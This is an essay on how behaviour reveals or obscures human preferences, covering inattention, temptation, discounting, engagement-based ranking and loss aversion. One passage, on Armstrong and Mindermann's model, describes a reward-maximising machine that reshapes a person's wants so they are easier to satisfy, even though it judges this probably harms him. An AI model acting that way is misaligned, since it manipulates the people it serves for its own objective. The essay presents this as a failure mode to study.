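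Suppose first only that the viewer gets better at choosing, meaning that the average enjoyment lost per film, compared with always watching the best kind, shrinks towards zero. A program can then recommend whatever the viewer watched last. In total, the viewer loses at most about one film's worth of enjoyment more than they lost through their own experiments. But no program is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes the other kinds. One viewer who settles on thrillers may like comedies almost as much, while another may hate them, so if the thrillers run out, the program will have no way to tell whether to recommend comedies.

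The second assumption is that the viewer follows the noisy-choice model throughout, using estimates of enjoyment that become accurate quickly enough. The early errors then matter less and less, and the observer can eventually infer how much more the viewer enjoys one kind of film than another from how often the viewer chooses each. The observer still has to know the noise scale and fix the total of the rewards.

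In both cases the viewer has a fixed taste and is discovering it. Someone who acquires a taste for thrillers by watching them would behave in much the same way, but their earlier choice of comedies would not have been a mistake.

### When an option goes unnoticed

Norma might also have taken the yellow box because she never saw the red one. If an analyst allows any pattern of inattention, choices reveal nothing about preferences, because the person may have noticed only the thing they took. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, get round this with a single assumption: if someone does not notice an option, removing it does not change what else they notice. Writing $\Gamma(S)$ for the options a person notices in a set $S$,

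$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus x) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S).$$

The assumption holds for someone who looks only at the first page of search results or the three cheapest suppliers, and for someone who deliberately decides which options are worth examining.

Suppose Norma chooses lunch from four menus as follows. The last two columns give two explanations that fit her choices.

| Menu | Her choice | What she notices, if she ranks salad first, then pasta, then soup | What she notices, if she ranks pasta first, then soup, then salad |
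|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta, soup, salad | Pasta | Pasta, soup | Pasta, soup, salad |
| Pasta, soup | Pasta | Pasta, soup | Pasta, soup |
| Soup, salad | Soup | Soup | Soup, salad |
| Pasta, salad | Salad | Pasta, salad | Salad |

Norma chooses pasta from the full menu but switches to salad when the soup is removed. If she had not noticed the soup, then under the assumption she would have noticed the same dishes after its removal and chosen pasta again. So she did notice the soup, and since she chose pasta anyway, she prefers pasta to soup. This preference holds in every explanation of her choices that satisfies the assumption, but salad could be her favourite dish in one such explanation and her least favourite in another.

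We can test the theory without knowing what Norma likes. It would be false if one switch implied that she prefers pasta to soup and another implied that she prefers soup to pasta. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that a person's choices fit the theory if and only if the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

They also show that choices can badly mislead an analyst who ignores attention. Imagine a shop that keeps biscuits and crisps in its first aisle whenever it has them. The aisle holds two products, and cereal goes there only if the crisps have sold out, so a shopper who visits only this aisle never buys cereal when the shop has crisps. She buys biscuits when everything is in stock, cereal when the crisps sell out, and tea, which has now reached the first aisle, when the biscuits sell out too. We can infer from the first switch that she prefers biscuits to crisps, and from the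 second that she prefers cereal to biscuits. She therefore prefers cereal to crisps, but Bernheim's own welfare criterion, which relies on what people choose when both options are available, would rank them the other way.

The method learns only from people whose choices look inconsistent. If Norma always took pasta when it was available and soup when it wasn't, she might have compared every dish or noticed only the one she ordered. The assumption about attention can also be false, because removing products from a crowded shelf may make people notice another product, even if they had never noticed the ones removed.

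Choices alone may not show which part of a theory describes attention and which describes preference. Bernheim imagines two economists who agree that people give each option two scores, discard the options whose first score is too low, and choose the remaining option with the highest second score. One economist thinks people pick the best of the options they notice, while the other thinks they pick the most noticeable of the options that are good enough. They predict the same choices but disagree about what is good for the chooser. Bernheim suggests that evidence about attention could help, such as tracking people's eye movements or paying them to recall what was on a list. These tests do not depend on what anyone wants, though they are less useful if people also tend to look longer at things they like.

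### Thinking as a cost

Psychologists have documented many errors that people make, but Ho and Griffiths point out that these errors are specific to particular situations, so it is hard to know which to expect in a new one. Resource-rational models try to explain them by the single principle that people maximise expected reward, given the limits of their minds and the time and effort that thinking takes. On this view, it can be sensible for people to overlook something important because their attention is more useful elsewhere.

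Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply this principle to driving. In their model, a driver first decides which objects to think about and then makes the best plan for a world that contains only those. The value of thinking about a set of objects $C$ is

$$V(\pi_C) - |C|,$$

where $V(\pi_C)$ is what the resulting plan earns in the real world and $|C|$ is the number of objects. Suppose a driver wants to overtake. A plan that considers the car ahead and a car in the passing lane earns 100, one that considers only the car ahead earns 40 because it sometimes ends in a crash, and considering a parked car as well makes no difference to the plan. The three values are 98, 39 and 97, so the driver should ignore the parked car. Banerjee and colleagues also allow for habits. Someone who learned to drive in southern California,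 for example, may tend to ignore ice.

They tested whether a program could infer such habits from simulated driving. In a simple grid world, drivers earned 100 points for reaching a goal and lost 100 for hitting a parked car or 10 for hitting a cone. Ice made them slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits, each making 125 journeys. The program recovered habits about ice and cones fairly well but had more trouble with parked cars, because hitting one loses so many points that drivers have good reason to watch for them whatever their habits. In a second test, with 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to infer their habits.

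A program that ignored attention did worse. The researchers gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, to see whether a taste for ice could explain the behaviour of a driver who had not noticed it. The driver it inferred was more erratic, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly used one of two icy patches that the original driver had used about equally. This is good evidence against a simple taste for ice, but it does not rule out every alternative reward function. The log-probability reward, which gives high values to whatever a person usually does, could reproduce how often the driver makes each move from each square. A better test would be to point out the ice, since only a driver who had overlooked it should then start avoiding it.

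All these drivers were simulated, and the program was given their preferences and had to infer only their habits of attention. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both together for future work. There is some evidence that real people's attention follows incentives. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, by Caplin and Dean, presents a test of whether people acquire costly information optimally. In simple experiments, people adjusted their attention to the rewards as the theory predicts. The paper also derives limits on how far choices can reveal the cost of attention.

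Those limits matter because the effort of thinking could belong either to the reward function, as something people dislike, or to the planner, as a limit on what they can work out. Suppose a couple could save £20 a year on electricity by spending an evening comparing tariffs, but they watch a film instead. Perhaps they dislike comparing tariffs and would gladly pay £20 to avoid it, so they made no mistake. Or perhaps they wouldn't mind the work but get lost in the tables, and would like to avoid losing the £20. Finding the best tariff for them would help in either case, but giving them clearer tables to work through would help only in the second. Which explanation is right is a factual question, and one could ask the couple. But an analyst who thinks people ought to take more care of their money will be tempted to call the dislike a limitation.

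### Not noticing and not caring

If people attend to what matters to them, inattention is evidence about what they want. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The teacher always keeps the cup upright but carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The teacher may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on the cup.

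In their model, the probability of a demonstrated path $\tau$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ measures some feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the teacher cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the teacher pays to it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects the path. If the product is zero, no number of further demonstrations of the same kind will reveal which factor is responsible.

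Their robot therefore asks the teacher about features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the teacher were controlling them. It says that it is uncertain how to handle, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with this in mind. It then learns from both sets, giving more weight to the new demonstrations for the feature it asked about and to the old ones for all other features.

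Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. In one condition the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, in another it first showed them the path it would take, and in a third it only asked for more demonstrations. On average, the first condition improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the other two made it slightly worse (by 0.016 and 0.018). Without the weighting, the demonstrations from the first condition also made the reward worse, and with the same weighting in all three conditions the differences were no longer statistically significant. The question seems to help mainly by giving the robot information about what the teacher was attending to.

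The researchers told everyone beforehand that the robot should stay away from people and electronics, in order to isolate the effect of directing attention. The experiment therefore does not test whether the question can distinguish inattention from indifference. In ordinary use, the question might suggest to an indifferent teacher that the robot should avoid laptops. Merker and colleagues propose first asking whether the feature matters at all, which seems better, though an indifferent teacher may still say yes to be polite.

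A normative commitment could also enter before the robot asks anything. In the simulated version with extra objects on the table, the robot asked only about features that a language model predicted a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This saves time, and the prediction may be accurate for most people. But if a teacher cares about an object that the model excluded, such as a bowl that belonged to their grandmother, the robot won't ask about it.

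Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that someone might see inattention as reflecting preference and want to count it when judging welfare. They reply that this requires a more definite view of how people come to consider some options and ignore others. A man who never notices charity collection boxes may be busy, or he may have learned not to see them because he does not want to give. Removing the boxes would not change his behaviour in either case.

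### Which facts a person should have in mind

It is obvious which one fact Norma needs, but someone buying a sausage could learn how much fat it contains, how the pig lived or what the farmer earned, and any of these facts might change the choice. Bernheim limits the problem by counting only conflicts with information already available to the person. But he also counts failures to use that information. The pedestrians know which way the traffic comes from but do not think of it, and a voter who ignores the names at the bottom of a list has not considered all the candidates.

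The shopper may likewise know how pigs live but not think of it. We can confidently call the pedestrian's lapse a mistake because nearly everyone wants to cross the road alive, but a vegetarian and a butcher would disagree about whether the shopper has forgotten anything important. Bernheim's second condition may not settle this, even if the shopper chooses differently after watching a film about a pig farm. The film might have corrected the shopper's picture of the sausage, or it might just have made one consideration more prominent, and Bernheim accepts that even direct judgements may depend on which aspects of an experience are prominent at the time. If a plain statement of the same facts changes nothing, the second explanation is more likely, and then the film has not revealed a mistake.

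People also sometimes prefer not to know. Suppose a woman whose father died of an incurable hereditary disease declines a test for it. Bernheim notes that anxiety, hope and fear about the future are part of how people feel now, so she may have good reason to avoid the result. But an analyst who counts the result as available to her could treat her present plans as a mistake, because she might retire earlier or save more if she knew it. The analyst can respect her choice by treating knowledge as one of the things she has preferences about. Her behaviour alone may not reveal this preference, though, since Masatlioglu and colleagues' assumption holds equally for people who are unaware of an option and people who have decided not to look.

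The distinction between means and ends is hardest to maintain when people predict their own feelings. If Norma ultimately wants to feel satisfied, then the fruit, like the box, is a means, and every choice she makes is indirect. Bernheim thinks we can still trust her choice between apples and pears, because she has eaten both and knows what to expect. People know less about how they will feel after a year of long train commutes. He suggests that if house buyers misjudge this, researchers could use commuters' reported well-being to predict what better-informed buyers would choose.

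This requires deciding what counts as a correct prediction. Most people say they would be extremely unhappy if they had a colostomy, which reroutes waste through an opening in the abdomen. People who have had one report being about as happy as anyone else, which could mean that the rest of us are wrong about how we would feel. But Bernheim notes that these patients are often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation, and suspects that they rate their happiness against a new idea of what is normal. He therefore treats such ratings only as clues to what informed people would choose. That rule is reasonable for finding out what the patients want, but someone who thinks people ultimately want to feel content would trust the ratings more, and would tell a frightened patient before the operation that the fear is a mistake.

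## People give in to temptation

Norma takes the yellow box because she is wrong about what it contains. But people can also act against their own plans without any false beliefs. A man may decide on Monday to skip dessert on Friday and then order one on Friday, having learned nothing new about desserts. Economists usually call the extra weight he gives to immediate pleasures present bias. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, prefer the more neutral "present focus", since "bias" implies that he made a mistake.

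Hyperbolic discounting describes this tendency with a formula. A reward worth $v$ that arrives after a delay of $d$ days has a present value of

$$\frac{v}{1 + kd},$$

where $k$ measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose $k$ is 0.2 a day and a woman can have £100 now or £110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's £110 is worth only £91.70 to her now, so she takes the £100. If the choice is between £100 in 30 days and £110 in 31 days, the present values are £14.30 and £15.30, so she prefers to wait. The extra day raises the divisor by a fifth when the money is due now (from 1 to 1.2), but by less than 3 per cent when it is a month away (from 7 to 7.2). If she is free to change her mind, she will stick with the £110 until the £100 is five days away, when both are worth £50 to her, and then switch.

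Most programs that infer preferences assume exponential discounting instead, which multiplies a reward by the same factor $\gamma$ for every day of delay. The later sum is then worth $1.1\gamma$ times the earlier one however far off both are, so the woman would never switch. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that no other form of discounting rules out such switches, and that people in experiments reverse their preferences in the way hyperbolic discounting predicts.

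Anyone can look for such a reversal without knowing whether people ought to be patient. It may have causes other than temptation. The woman might take the £100 because her rent is due or because she doubts that the experimenter will come back tomorrow. But whether either is true is also a factual question, and people who disagree about how much one should save could still agree on the answer.

### Joining a gym and going home

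What a person does over several steps also depends on whether they expect to change their mind. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising then costs 16 in effort and brings benefits worth 30 one step later. With $k$ equal to 1 per step, joining and exercising looks worthwhile from the start:

$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1.$$

Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and going home is worth 0.

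A naive person doesn't foresee this reversal, so he joins the gym but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees it and never joins. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function and discount rate. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting might conclude that the sophisticated person doesn't care about fitness and that the naive person values gym membership for its own sake.

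The naive person makes a factual error about what he will do, like the students who mispredicted when they would finish their theses. A fitness instructor and a friend who hates gyms can agree that he initially considered paying for an unused membership the worst of the three outcomes, but they will disagree about which of the other two he really wanted.

### Doughnuts and the vegetarian café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for temptation. The program models many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount and how erratically they choose. Some do not discount at all, and the rest are naive or sophisticated. All follow the noisy-choice model, with future rewards divided by $1 + kd$.

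The two types of discounter differ in how they predict their own later choices. When a naive person imagines a choice three steps ahead, she assumes she will weigh the options as she does today, with a delay of 3. A sophisticated person sets the delay to 0, because the choice will be in the present when she makes it. The program starts with a uniform prior over each quantity and calculates which of these possible people would probably have behaved as observed.

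Evans and colleagues tried it on walks through a small simulated town. Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but turns off and eats at a doughnut shop. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a branch of the same chain nearer to where she started. The program infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnuts.

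Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. If she is sophisticated, the café's appeal must be moderate relative to her discount rate. If she had cared little about the café, she would have gone straight to the nearest doughnuts, and if she had cared a great deal, she could have taken the short route without giving in. When the program also allows for false beliefs, it finds another explanation: Beth wanted noodles and did not know that the noodle shop on her route was closed.

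In a third example, someone eats at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once. The program gives a 59 per cent probability that this person prefers the café. A program that does not allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts, treats the trip to the café as noise and makes vague predictions about the next trip. Allowing for temptation should therefore improve prediction, though Evans and colleagues did not test this on real diners' choices.

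Two experiments compared the program's inferences with people's. In the first, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier walks. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation below these, because it explains the walks only if the person's likings fall within a narrow range.

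In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 59 per cent, but that figure is a degree of confidence, not a share of people. With a margin of error of 7 points, the result is compatible with an even split. Still, it shows that many people don't simply assume that someone prefers whatever they choose most often.

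Alice and Beth are fictional, so participants' judgements about what they wanted could not be right or wrong, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement. The names of the restaurants may also have affected those judgements. If Alice had set out for doughnuts and ended up in the vegetarian café, participants might have said that she came to her senses, even though she would have changed course in the same way. Swapping the names would show how much participants relied on the route and how much on their views about doughnuts.

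The program reports the reward before discounting as the person's preference, so it treats the temptation of a nearby doughnut as an obstacle to getting what the person wants. This is a choice, because a programmer could keep every equation and report the discounted values instead.

### When the analyst knows how someone discounts

Even an analyst who has decided to serve people's long-term wishes may be unable to work out what those wishes are. Compare the naive gym member with a second man, who enjoys the act of joining, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from being fit:

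| | Joining | Exercising | Benefits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Second man | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Both men are naive and have a $k$ of 1, and going home is worth 0 to each. At the start, joining is worth 1 to the first man, as before, and also 1 to the second, who plans to join and go home. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −1 to each. If they follow the noisy-choice model with the same amount of noise, they will join and exercise equally often, so nobody could tell them apart from any record of their visits. But a helper who counted every reward in full, however late it came, would urge the first man to exercise, for a total of 13 instead of −1, and advise the second not to.

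Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every task that ends after a limited number of steps, even if the analyst knows the person's discount function, noise level and type. For any true reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but leads to different choices under a second discount function, unless both discount functions give the next step the same weight relative to the present. The result also applies when the person discounts exponentially and a helper wants to use a different rate.

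An economist who chose a baseline by assuming that the last step is worth zero would pick out the second man without any evidence about fitness. It would be better to ask each man how he feels after exercising, or find out what he would pay to be fit without the effort.

### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies infer what very large numbers of people want, mostly by predicting what will hold their attention. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

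*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host. A guest sits down next to a bowl of crisps and eats nearly all of them. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, a user consists of two decision-makers. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. System 1 reacts only to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one before system 2 can intervene. Each post is worth $\bar v$ to system 2 on average while system 2 is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each post, system 2 remains interested with probability $q$. Each post appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's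 moreishness. For someone who opens the app, the average number of posts viewed is

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the average benefit to system 2 is

$$\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the posts that system 2 wanted, and the second covers those that the user views after system 2 has had enough. If the benefit would be negative, system 2 stays away altogether. With $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, making the content more moreish has these effects:

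| Moreishness | Average posts viewed | Average benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A company that watched only the number of posts viewed would think its changes were working until the user suddenly quit. It could also have raised the average number of posts viewed to 9 without any moreishness, by holding system 2's interest for longer, and the user's benefit would then have been 9 instead of 1. Even a company that sincerely wants to please its users can't use session length to distinguish these cases. Some moreishness can also leave the user better off, if posts that appeal to system 1 are worth more to system 2 as well.

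Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the "actual" ones. They also give system 1 a utility, but leave it out when calculating the user's welfare. If a user enjoys the extra posts enough, counting that enjoyment could turn the loss in the table into a gain, even though the user's behaviour would be the same.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking program had selected for each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

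Overall, participants were slightly more likely to want the tweets the program selected, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they were less likely to want them, by 0.18. Milli and colleagues also found that the selected tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with tweets in chronological order.

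The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only one moment in 2023. Within those limits, it is good evidence that engagement and stated wishes differ, at least for politics, but weaker evidence that the stated wishes are wiser. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated wishes, the new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it removed tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. Someone who thinks people ought to hear from their opponents would not call this an improvement.

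Temptation may also explain less of the gap than the comparison with crisps suggests. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of the same site, now called X, in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label the values posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with the values each user said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with users' own, and the mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

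People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. According to code that the company published in 2023, the ranking program could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they disagree with, receive more of them and reply again. They did not test this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, some of those users did not lack self-control. Someone who argues with a post because they think it deserves an answer is acting as they intend, and the company is wrong to treat the reply as a request for more posts like it.

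### Changing what people do and calling it a preference

A ranking program also influences the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this problem. In their model, every situation has two versions, one in which a machine has left the person alone and one in which it has interfered. When left alone, the person rationally maximises a reward function $R$. If the machine interferes, it picks another reward function, $R^a$, and the person acts to maximise that instead.

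As with the advertisements, the person may now want what $R^a$ rewards, or may still want what $R$ rewards while the machine forces them to act against it. A third explanation fits everything the person does: the interference destroyed their rationality but, by coincidence, pushed them towards exactly what they now want. Armstrong and Mindermann think it very improbable that the person really wants what $R^a$ rewards, but observing the person further can't rule this out.

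Even a small probability can be enough to make interference look attractive to a machine that maximises expected reward. Suppose a man can get at most 1 unit of reward an evening, and that over 30 evenings his real wants, which are hard to satisfy, would earn him 10. The machine could get him to watch videos every evening. By his real wants he would then earn 9.5, but by the wants that the machine has chosen for him he would earn the full 30. If the machine gives a probability of 5 per cent to his really having the new wants, interfering has an expected value of

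$$0.05 \times 30 + 0.95 \times 9.5 \approx 10.5.$$

This is more than 10, so the machine interferes, although it assigns a 95 per cent probability to this making him worse off. It can always choose wants that are easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply their regret test with $R$ as the standard, so they judge by what the man wanted before. That seems right for the videos. But a friend who took him to the opera until he loved it would also have changed his behaviour, and those evenings might be a waste by the same standard. Most people would want to treat the two cases differently, but the equations provide no way to do so. We could add the conditions that he knew what was happening and could have refused, but these concern how people ought to treat one another as well as what he wants.

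### Pizza or salad

The same question of authority arises when nobody has interfered. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine that Norma prefers salad for lunch when she thinks about it beforehand, but prefers pizza when lunchtime comes. Economists usually represent this with a simpler relative of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person at time $t$ maximises

$$u_t + \beta \sum_{s=t+1}^{T} \delta^{\,s-t} u_s.$$

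Here $u_s$ is the reward at time $s$, $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor, and a $\beta$ below 1 reduces the weight of all future rewards. Suppose that pizza gives Norma 6 more units of pleasure than salad at lunch and 8 fewer units of health later, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. In the morning, both effects are in the future, so pizza is worth $0.5 \times (6 - 8) = -1$ compared with salad. At lunch, it is worth $6 - 0.5 \times 8 = 2$.

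Many economists use Norma's morning preferences to judge how well off she is, which means setting $\beta$ to 1. One argument for this is that in the morning she weighs lunch and later health equally, giving neither extra weight for being close. But the equation doesn't make equal weights correct. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that one could just as well say that people are happiest living in the moment and think too much when they plan. On that reading, which predicts the same lunches, Norma's lunchtime weights are the true ones, and in the morning she gives health twice as much weight, relative to pleasure, as it really has for her.

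Another argument for the morning is that the far-sighted preference usually lasts longer. The woman waiting for £110 preferred it for 25 of the 30 days. But that count depends on how early someone asked her, so it is an odd way to settle the matter. People also don't always have a single far-sighted preference. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite research by Read and van Leeuwen on ordering food a week in advance, where the choice can depend on whether people are hungry when they order.

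One argument for respecting Norma's choice at lunch is that she knows more then, because hunger reminds her how good pizza is. Another is that many cultures value living in the present. Bernheim and Taubinsky suspect that support for the long-run view may come from successful workaholics who impose their own values on others, which they call "type-A paternalism". They mention the adage that few people on their deathbeds regret spending too little time at the office. The adage is poor evidence, though, because dying people no longer need to earn a living. And even if economists favour the long-run view because they are workaholics, the view could still be right.

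Hunger might also make Norma overestimate how good the pizza will be, and this can be tested. She could predict her enjoyment in the morning and again at noon, then rate the meal as she eats it. If her noon predictions are reliably too high, that is a factual reason to discount her choice at lunch. If her morning predictions are reliably too low, that is a factual reason to discount her plan. Bernheim and Rangel made a similar argument about addiction in 2004. They cited evidence that addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that addicts overestimate how rewarding the drug will be when they encounter those cues. People who disagree about pleasure and prudence could accept that this is a mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky stress that the mechanism is specific to addiction, and they know of little comparable evidence about ordinary impatience.

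If both of Norma's predictions are accurate, she understands pizza and salad equally well at both times and still ranks them differently. Bernheim's own criterion would leave this conflict unresolved, which respects both of her judgements but is little use to a canteen manager who has room for only one dish. If a friend breaks the same resolution every day for a year, that shows only that the conflict is stable, not which side should win, though leaving it unresolved may seem too cautious to someone who has watched it happen.

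### Commitments and regrets

Norma might pay £2 in the morning for an arrangement that prevents her from buying pizza at noon, much as Beth walked further to avoid the doughnut shop. Paying would show that she expects to change her mind and cares enough to stop herself from acting on it. It would rule out the theory that she never cared about salad and would be strong evidence that she is sophisticated.

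Norma's commitment would not show that she really wants salad. As Bernheim and Taubinsky point out, people have to choose a commitment in advance, so treating it as decisive assumes that advance choices are the ones to trust. At noon, Norma might offer £3 to cancel the arrangement. A lack of commitment doesn't show what people really want either, because a naive person doesn't expect to give in and so sees no need to commit.

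People may also make commitments for another reason. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed that people care about which options are available as well as which one they choose. Norma may find it unpleasant to resist a pizza in front of her, and may pay to have it out of sight. If so, her preferences are consistent and she makes no mistake at any time of day. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that an analyst can explain away almost any inconsistency by assuming that a person cares about something more, so each such assumption needs support from evidence other than choices. For example, an analyst could ask Norma how she felt eating salad when pizza was on the menu and when it wasn't.

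Regret looks more promising because it comes after she has experienced the outcome, but it may favour the present as much as her judgement at noon did. By three o'clock, the pleasure of the pizza is over and she still feels heavy. She might also have regretted the salad if she had watched her colleagues eat pizza. Her regret is stronger evidence of what she prefers if she has learned something, for instance that the pizza wasn't very good, since that gives her a factual reason to choose differently tomorrow.

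The clearest cases may be those in which people wish they weren't doing something while they do it. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Similarly, if a user says during a long session that she would rather stop and then keeps scrolling, her behaviour conflicts with both her plan and her present judgement. A company could look for such cases by interrupting some sessions at random and asking users whether they want to stop. Some would say yes because they think they ought to, so the company should also give them an easy way to leave and see who takes it. A user who says she is enjoying herself and stays has given the company no reason to call her scrolling a mistake, even if she had planned to be asleep by eleven.

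## People weigh losses and small probabilities heavily

People give extra weight to immediate outcomes, and they also weigh uncertain outcomes unevenly. Suppose a friend offers a man a coin toss that pays him £110 if it lands heads and costs him £100 if it lands tails. He would gain £5 on average, and he trusts the coin, can afford to lose and has nothing against gambling, but he refuses. Whether an assistant that manages his money should accept such offers for him depends on why he refused.

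### Two theories of risky choice

Under expected utility theory, a gamble whose outcomes $x_i$ have probabilities $p_i$ has the value

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $u(x)$ is the utility of outcome $x$. According to *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, economists who use the theory usually attribute caution to the diminishing value of wealth. An extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps.

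This explanation works badly for small bets. If the man refuses the toss, each pound he could win must be worth less to him, on average, than 10/11 of each pound he could lose. If he would refuse it however rich he was, a pound must lose at least an eleventh of its value to him with every £210 he gains. Once he was £21,000 richer, an extra pound would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth now. He would also have to turn down an even chance of losing £2,000 or winning £1 billion. An analyst who explained the coin toss this way would conclude that he has almost no use for more money, and would give him bad advice about his pension.

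Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 as a description of what people actually do. Collins, in *Prospect theory*, describes its main features. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain (loss aversion). They also replace probabilities with decision weights. For a gamble with at most one gain and one loss, the value is

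$$\sum_i w(p_i)\,v(x_i), \qquad v(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{for gains} \\ -\lambda\,|x| & \text{for losses.} \end{cases}$$

This version leaves out one feature, which is that each further pound gained or lost matters less than the one before. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that $\lambda$, the weight on losses, was about 2.25 for a typical participant. For gains, they used the weighting function

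$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with $\gamma = 0.61$. A 1 per cent chance then counts as 5.5 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance as only 91 per cent.

Probability weighting affects both sides of an even bet about equally, so it can be left out of the coin toss. The toss then scores

$$0.5 \times 110 - 0.5 \times 2.25 \times 100 = -57.5,$$

and the man refuses. With the extra weight on losses removed, it scores +5.

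Predicting people's choices doesn't require deciding which of these numbers is right. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) gave robots a version of prospect theory to help them anticipate what their human partners would do. In one example, people choose between $100 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, so a robot that assumed people choose noisily and value money linearly would expect most of them to take it. But people tend to take the $100. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, an 80 per cent chance counts as 61 per cent, which makes the gamble worth about $79. In user studies, Kwon and colleagues found evidence that their model predicted people's risky choices better than the noisy-choice model. They call the cautious choice "suboptimal", but that label doesn't affect the robot's forecast.

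### Whether to take the bet

The label determines whether an assistant acting for the man accepts the toss. The assistant accepts if it treats his loss aversion as a bias, because the toss scores +5 without the bias, and declines if it treats loss aversion as one of his preferences.

Expected utility theory does not settle which assistant is right. It allows $u$ to have a kink at the man's present wealth, with each pound above it worth 1 and each pound below it worth 2.25. The expected utility of the toss is then −57.5, as in prospect theory. The assistant that accepts the bet must also assume that only the man's final wealth should count, and not whether he got there by winning or losing. This assumption is a judgement about which of his concerns deserve attention. Many economists find it obvious, but a man who hates losing may not share it.

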